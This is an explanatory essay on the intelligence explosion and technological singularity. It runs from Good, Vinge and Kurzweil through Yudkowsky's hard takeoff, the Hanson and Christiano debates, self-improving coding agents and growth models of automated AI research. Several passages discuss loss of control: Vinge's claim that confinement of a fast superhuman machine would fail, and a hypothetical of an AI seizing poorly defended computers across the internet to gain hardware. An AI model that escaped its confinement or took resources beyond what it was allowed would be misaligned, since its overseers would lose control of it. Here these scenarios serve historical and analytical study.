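# The intelligence explosion and the technological singularity, from I. J. Good to automated researchers

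## Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on machines that surpass people

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that AI itself drives, with each improvement speeding up the next. The process underneath it is recursive self-improvement: AI contributes to the making of better AI, which contributes more in turn. Mathematicians who had worked with the first electronic computers were discussing versions of the idea in the 1950s. Decades passed before anyone had enough compute to put it to a test. (Compute is computing power, which developers use to train AI models, to run them and to carry out research experiments.)

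"Technological singularity" is a related term with a less settled meaning. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, uses it for the point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the word in 2005, uses it for a merger of human and machine intelligence that he expects in 2045. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, such claims all predict that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate until it breaks the continuity of human history. The early versions by I. J. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil rely on different causes of growth, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

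### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

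Six years later, Good turned the remark into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper is largely about how brains store meaning, and the famous part is one paragraph long. That paragraph starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every mathematician at mathematics but ran a laboratory poorly would not meet it.

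The next premise is that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human engineer. The first such machine would be the best that people could build, and it could then design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

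Good attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out this clause, along with the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought the machine was necessary as well as dangerous. His condition is also odd, because it leaves people relying on the machine to tell them how to control it.

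Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. His premises imply one machine that is better than the first, but they don't establish how much better it would be, or whether the machine after that would gain as much again. The machines could therefore improve slowly and then stop improving.

### The premise Good left out

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as explicit premises so that critics could see exactly which claims they could dispute. He defined AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, and AI+ as artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and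 if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Each is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters", which sets aside wars, bans and lack of interest. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, a much slower pace than most enthusiasts expect.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people first reach AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is "extendible", meaning easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in software, is not obviously extendible, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers did take the machine-learning route, so this premise is better supported now than it was in 2010.

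The step from AI+ to AI++ is where Good's gap lies. Call the creator of the first AI+ system AI₀, the system itself AI₁, the system that AI₁ creates AI₂, and so on. If every system exceeds its creator by the same ratio δ, then

intelligence of AIₙ = δⁿ × intelligence of AI₀.

With δ at 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. This requires the ratio to hold from one generation to the next. Chalmers calls that assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, recursive self-improvement would continue without an explosion, because intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

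The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit close to the human level, or if greater intelligence does not lead to better design. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop just short of such a limit. He considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind, but replies that small differences between designers can produce large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, who gave the world the computer, whereas an average person would have given it nothing important. This example is thin support because it compares two people facing the same problem, while the thesis concerns a succession of designers, each of whom starts after the previous one has made the easier improvements. Economists later used growth models to estimate how fast the returns to research fall.

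Chalmers also addresses the objection that "intelligence" is not a single thing. His argument requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can build still better ones. Other abilities then improve to the extent that they correlate with it. That correlation can fail, and programming ability could improve faster than scientific judgement or wisdom. He guessed that the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people, or the machines themselves, might decline to build the next system.

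In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion. If designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four, so infinitely many doublings would take four years. Infinitely many doublings are physically impossible. The calculation also assumes that thinking is the only part of the work that takes time, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

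### Vinge and the limit on prediction

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in print in 1983. In a 1993 paper, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he credited two predecessors, John von Neumann and Good. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled von Neumann talking in the 1950s about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman minds. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

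Good had considered only a machine. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge called improving people through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. In his view, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

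Vinge also added the claim that people cannot rely on their existing models to forecast anything after the singularity, when "our old models must be discarded." He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had been the first to meet this limit, as "an opaque wall across the future," because their most diligent extrapolations now reached the unknowable in the near future. The claim depends on a distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and a forecaster might guess what it would do by imagining people with more time. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge's comparison is a dog's mind running at high speed, which might never arrive at a human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. If superintelligence is of the strong sort, people may be similarly unable to forecast its actions.

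Vinge didn't expect such a machine to be docile either. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail if the machine thought a million times faster than its keepers. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine weaker, and competitors would outdo it with an unrestricted one. Because of this competition, he thought the singularity was unavoidable if it was possible. Chalmers later heard a version of this argument from cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the US government would not block such research because it would fear that a foreign power would get there first.

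Vinge also described how the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but some suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. In that case, or if the philosophical critics of machine thought were right, Vinge expected hardware improvement to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design work needed to continue it. There would be very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up", and the resulting golden age would also be the end of progress. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers used more processors in parallel, and total computing power kept rising.

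### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Good's explosion begins when a machine takes over the designing, whereas Kurzweil describes a process that people have been driving all along. They use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress compounds, and he extends this "law of accelerating returns" to technology in general. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he wrote that the twenty-first century would bring "more like 20,000 years" of progress rather than a hundred, measured at the rate when he was writing.

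Kurzweil's evidence comes mostly from computing. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that the price-performance of information technology, roughly what a dollar buys, doubles every year, and he forecast a billionfold increase in 25 years. Annual doubling over that period gives only about a 34-millionfold increase. A billionfold increase requires an average doubling time of ten months, and Kurzweil does hold that the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

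Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, expected machine intelligence to match human intelligence "within a quarter century" and then far surpass it. He dated the singularity to 2045 by comparing the projected output of computing hardware with the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that the calculation uses the hardware produced in a year instead of the total in existence, though this is probably a small error. A larger problem is that Kurzweil gives no clear reason why the machines he expects in the early 2030s would not already transform the world, so 2045 is best read as an upper bound. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult, though not impossible, to see. He does not mean a mathematical infinity.

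Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 that running the same software on faster computers does not make them more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the rest of their case premise by premise. To get the software, people would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would slow the scientific route. The more closely neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance enlarges the remaining task. Progress would therefore slow over time instead of accelerating as it does on Kurzweil's curve.

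Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. He also answered that software had been improving along with hardware, and that the brain's design cannot hold more information than the genome that specifies it, so much of the variation must come from repeated patterns and from learning. The genome argument limits how much information the design contains, but it does not show that anyone could work out the design by 2045, and Allen and Greaves had the stronger case on the brain. Their argument still fails, because it needs all three routes to stay closed, and developers have since made substantial progress on the third by training large neural networks on data without a detailed theory of the brain.

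### How the forecasts have fared

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about the design was much better. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought it would have to be "ultraparallel", which is a fair description of the neural networks and chips behind current AI.

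Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left, and some prominent people think the event has begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements made this year by Elon Musk in January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in July, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who more cautiously places humanity "in the foothills". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, speaks of "the early stages" in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). All four have built AI companies, so they have an interest in the claim. They can also point to 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model and posted by OpenAI in October, that address more than 370 outstanding problems.

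Kahn reports that Clark takes the singularity to be the moment when AI speeds up science beyond what people can easily follow. By that definition, mathematicians who face months or years of reading may feel it has come. Vinge's test is stricter, since it requires superhuman intelligence and a runaway that follows from it. Forecasters still disagree about how near that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the odds of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts them at more than 50%. Even Erdil's figure is high enough to make the window Vinge gave in 1993 a respectable forecast. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. He may yet be right, as Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

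Kurzweil has kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that when he first named 2029, in 1999, a Stanford conference on the forecast estimated that it would take a hundred years. In that interview, about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he said 2029 was "starting to look like a conservative view" and repeated the 2045 date. He also kept both dates in an interview with Peter Diamandis on the Moonshots podcast, which TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes, saying "I still predict 2029". He thought Musk's date of 2026 was too early to convince people, but that 2027 or 2028 might convince them. His November contribution to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gives no dates and returns to his older theme that building such machines is a way for humans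 to expand who they are.

The 2029 forecast remains open, but it has held up far better than the conference's hundred years, partly because of its method. Chalmers had judged hardware trends a poor guide because the right algorithms were missing. They were missing, but the algorithms that eventually worked needed enormous amounts of compute, so the price of computing was relevant after all. The economist John Quiggin (2026) remains skeptical. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, he reissued his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in October with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always twenty years away.

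Kurzweil's 2045 date leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, which makes sense if a steady trend in computing sets the pace. By Good's reasoning, the interval should be much shorter, because machines would take over the design work early in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was considering an AI that rewrites its own code, thought it might last days.

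## Yudkowsky on seed AI and hard takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), turned Good's argument into a proposal for a particular kind of program. In a mailing-list message from late 1999, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again. The loop ends when the AI reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology.

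A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in days to months, too fast for people to respond. Yudkowsky's slogan for it was "AI go FOOM", and in 2008 he put the timescale at weeks or hours.

### Improving the part that does the improving

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, assumed that a seed AI would begin below human level and enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. Programmers would have to do most of the early work. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the program self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", meaning benevolent.

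Yudkowsky's clearest example of the self-improvement loop is in a 2008 blog post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Suppose someone asks an advanced AI to write a chess program. Writing the program leaves the AI unchanged. Now suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses the old one. The AI can install the new algorithm in itself, and all its later work benefits, including the search for a still better memory algorithm.

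Yudkowsky argues that people have never rewritten their own brains. Writing and science changed what people know and how they find things out, but the brain itself has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. He therefore thinks past economic growth is a poor guide to what a self-rewriting AI would do.

A program can rewrite its own code without undergoing a hard takeoff. An optimizing compiler, which translates programs into faster machine code, can be run on itself. This speeds it up once, perhaps by 50%, but further runs bring no improvement because the faster compiler uses the same optimizations as the slower one. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, improved for a few more rounds before stalling. J. Storrs Hall similarly argues that even if humans can eventually build an AI that is their equal, it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without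 limit.

### The chain-reaction comparison

To separate the programs that stall from those that take off, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrows a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. In the comparison, *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One initial improvement then leads to a total of

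1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.5 gives two improvements in total and a k of 0.9 gives ten, and then the process stops. If k is above 1, the sum grows without limit, and improvement continues until something else runs out.

The speed also depends on how long each round takes. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first to sustain a chain reaction, had a k of 1.0006 in December 1942, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes before shutting it down, which he could not have done at the faster rate.

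A hard takeoff therefore requires a k well above 1 and short rounds. Yudkowsky expects the AI to rewrite its software or obtain more servers rather than wait years for a new chip factory. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. The second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the returns are reinvested every hour.

He sketches three outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and AI never replaces most skilled workers. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as he thinks it is for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually through many contributors. In the "intelligence explosion", k is large and the rounds are quick. The outcome depends on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much thinking ability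 an AI gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is one possible answer to how large those returns are. Later growth models use a measurable counterpart of k called r.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a single self-improving AI should either peter out or explode. He compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate depends on the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and growth is exponential. An AI that improves itself adds this kind of feedback to a process that was already accelerating. He thinks only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would let it pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole" between the two outcomes.

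In a simple growth model, the keyhole between stalling and exploding is wide. Suppose that dy/dt = c·yᵖ, where y is the AI's ability and p measures how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. If p is above 1, y reaches infinity in a finite time, and if p equals 1, growth is exponential. For every p between 0 and 1, the AI neither stalls nor explodes, because y keeps rising without limit but each doubling takes longer than the last. Hanson raised a similar doubt in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he called it an open question which AIs would add this kind of feedback at all.

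Yudkowsky gave a better argument in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. Possible rates of improvement cover an enormous range, and people could comfortably follow only a small part of it, so an AI would probably improve much more slowly or much faster than that. A commenter answered that people would do the early work and supply the parts, which ties the process to a human timescale at the start. I think this is right, but it leaves open how long the tie would last. The length of each round of improvement also matters. Partly for this reason, Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models suggest.

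### Evidence from evolution and from spare hardware

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are high comes from human ancestry. Natural selection searches blindly, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. The fossil record doesn't show the slowdown that would be expected if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more search or brain tissue.

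He also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have evolved to be smaller and use less energy as their circuitry became more efficient. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that better circuitry made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

This is decent evidence against a barrier just below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, where a hard takeoff would have to occur. Yudkowsky also concedes that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time, so progress may have stayed steady only because selection pressure was rising. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also urges caution in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a technological civilization, so that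 ability could appear suddenly as a by-product, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities and should reach them more gradually.

The second body of evidence concerns computing hardware. *Hard Takeoff* imagines an AI on a thousand processors, improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, each later improvement would also run on the larger system. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Processors perform billions of steps a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second.

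Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. Nobody has shown that it couldn't, but developers reached today's abilities with methods that leave much less hardware idle. They train their best models on some of the largest computing clusters, so a model can't easily get thousands of times more compute to train its successor. But running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so a developer can run a great many copies on the chips used for training.

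### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in late 2008. Hanson thought the world economy might shift, over several years, to growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. He objected mainly to the idea that one project could race ahead of everyone else. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls Hanson as expecting a gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, which makes him sound more cautious than he was.

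Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project was as good a candidate for runaway improvement as any in history, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He thought minds, like cities, have too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign all at once.

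Hanson described the disagreement in terms of architecture (the few most important features of a system) and content (its many small parts). If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, the whole industry may grow quickly while no firm gets far ahead. To take over, one project would need a rapid series of architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, and Hanson considered even that "nowhere near enough".

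Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains of the team designing them, so the process did not feed back on itself. He also rejected the idea that many minds can substitute for a better one, since four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. He later compared sharing between countries with sharing between species. China can catch up with richer economies because knowledge crosses borders, but chimpanzees could not catch up with hominids because genes did not cross between them. He expected AI projects to be more like species, with designs too different for one to use another's improvements, so a project with a seven-day lead could make that lead permanent.

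Yudkowsky also argued that even if no AI outpaces the others, as Hanson expected, AIs as a group may outpace humans, because new algorithms can't be installed in human brains. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that attacking humans would threaten those institutions.

So far Hanson has done better on locality. Several companies have built models of similar ability on closely related architectures, and ideas pass between them through papers, open models and staff who change jobs. Yudkowsky had already moved partway towards this view in 2013, when he noted that open-source chess programs had improved faster through sharing. But Yudkowsky did better on hand-coded knowledge. Hanson spoke favorably of Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer fact by fact, while Yudkowsky thought it would pose no danger even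 with a Moon-sized computer to run on. Learning from data has since overtaken that approach.

### Christiano's slow takeoff and Thorstad's doubts

Christiano made the dispute about speed easier to test by defining slow takeoff in terms of economic output. In a slow takeoff, the world economy completes a doubling in four years before it begins its first doubling in one year. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year a doubling takes more than two decades. His main argument is that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is very good at it, and will already be speeding up research and changing the economy. Yudkowsky's chain reaction is a possible counterexample, because a pile with k just below 1 looks unimpressive until someone adds the next layer of uranium. But crossing k = 1 produces a sudden jump only if the rounds are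 short.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. He argues that sustained acceleration is a strong claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any part of the process that fails to improve can hold back the rest, and hardware has physical limits. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

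The chess example is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it appears, because whether returns seem to diminish depends on the scale. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Yudkowsky discusses the same example and adds that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. Thorstad's point about research effort is harder to answer. Chip density kept doubling only because the industry kept hiring, so an intelligence explosion requires AI to add research effort faster than the problems get harder.

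### Programs that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is probably the closest thing to a working seed AI. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

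The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. The agent examines records of its own failures, proposes a change to its software and writes the new version. The system then tests this version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it still works. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, so a version with mediocre scores may still lead to useful later versions. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

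These are large gains, and the agent did improve the software it used to make further improvements. For example, it found better ways to edit files and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. But the language model stayed fixed throughout. In Yudkowsky's terms, the system, much like Engelbart's team, rewrote its tools and working methods but could not change most of its intelligence.

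AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, does affect its underlying model, though indirectly. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one computation used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, or about a day in a three-month run. This is a real feedback loop, but the gain is small and helps only when Google trains another model.

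Investors are now funding more ambitious attempts. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* announces $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, for a company led by Richard Socher that wants AI to improve its own codebase. GV, which co-led the investment, summarizes the company's thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code." Clune, who also works there, argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that people will inevitably build such systems, so careful researchers should be among those who do.

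### Where neural networks depart from the seed

That slogan leaves out most of a modern AI, because the code that defines a large language model is fairly short and the model's abilities are in billions of numerical weights set by training. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* anticipated this problem in 2008. He expected the code of a working AI to be small and already well optimized, and the mind itself to consist of learned coefficients and connections that the AI might be unable to understand or reorganize. Another commenter replied that the AI could build a better AI instead, and that it makes no difference whether anyone calls the result "self".

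In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided the mind into five levels, from code and sensory modalities up to concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted a seed AI's first thoughts to be "choreographed", with the programmers working out all the machinery in advance and leaving nothing to emerge by itself. Developers of neural networks do nearly the opposite. LessWrong's community wiki page *recursive self improvement* accordingly lists neural networks among the architectures for which self-improvement would be harder.

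Today's models therefore lack the seed AI's defining ability to understand its own design in full and edit it directly. They fit other parts of the description well, since they began far below human level, write software, and can work on the algorithms and data used to train their successors. *Hard Takeoff* predicted that the real explosion would come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. An AI can meet that condition without being able to read its own weights.

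Yudkowsky has since put less weight on self-rewriting. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which did not redesign itself, learned Go from only the rules and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such rapid gains, and that reality had proved more extreme than his own side of the argument with Hanson. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games and score each one perfectly, whereas an AI testing a new way to train language models needs chips to run the experiment and has to wait for the results.

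## Growth models of automated AI research

Developers could use many copies of an automated researcher, an AI that can do a human AI researcher's job, instead of one program that rewrites itself. Economists had equations for a growing research workforce that faces ever harder problems, and forecasters have adapted them to ask whether such copies would set off an intelligence explosion.

### From one program to a workforce

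Tom Davidson built an influential early model in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measured progress in effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated the effective compute needed to train an AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work, and one that could automate 100%. He then simulated how quickly more spending, better chips and better algorithms would raise effective compute from the first level to the second, with partly automated research speeding up the later stages. His median estimate for the time between the two levels was about three years.

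Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized a faster version in June 2024 with the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. He thought their job would be easier to automate than most because it is entirely digital. Researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results.

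Aschenbrenner expected the chips of 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more, whereas a leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. If the new workforce made this progress ten times faster, it would achieve a decade's improvement, a 100,000-fold gain, in one year. He compared that gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The argument requires only that a millionfold increase in research effort speed up progress tenfold. He also described a slower path, in which the last tenth of the job takes longer to automate and the tenfold pace arrives in 2028 or 2029.

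His workforce estimate has held up well. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from the roughly ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would support 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation leaves no chips for paying customers and assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute than current models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that the first automated researchers might need so much compute that ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

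### The condition for acceleration

Extra researchers speed up progress, but each discovery leaves harder ones behind. The economist Charles Jones combined these effects in a 1995 model of economic growth, and most work on AI research uses a version of his equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little compute it needs to reach a given score. R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed workforce improves software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as the easier discoveries run out.

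While people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. After full automation, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing R with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = c · A^(φ+λ)

This has the same form as the simple model of Yudkowsky's takeoff keyhole, with φ + λ as the exponent, so the percentage growth rate rises as software improves if φ + λ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as requiring

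r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. It is the measurable counterpart of Yudkowsky's k. If r stays above 1 while the stock of chips is fixed, there is a software intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI that writes one paper a month and doubles its efficiency after two papers, so that the same chips can run two copies. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

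When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months and r = 0.8, the factor is 1.19, and a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, takes twelve years. The same improvement takes five years at r = 1 and just over three years at r = 1.2, where the factor is 0.89. In this last case, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, the series 6 + 5.3 + 4.8 + … has a finite sum, about 55 months, so the equation must stop working before then, most likely because r would fall as software approached the best that a fixed set of chips could run.

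Progress can be fast even when r is below 1, because automation also brings a large one-time increase in research effort. Eth and Davidson consider a case where this increase has cut the doubling time to one month and r is only 0.7. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, which they think is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together.

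### Estimates of the returns

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In a rough calculation, Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient in four years while the relevant staff at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold, which implies an r of 2.

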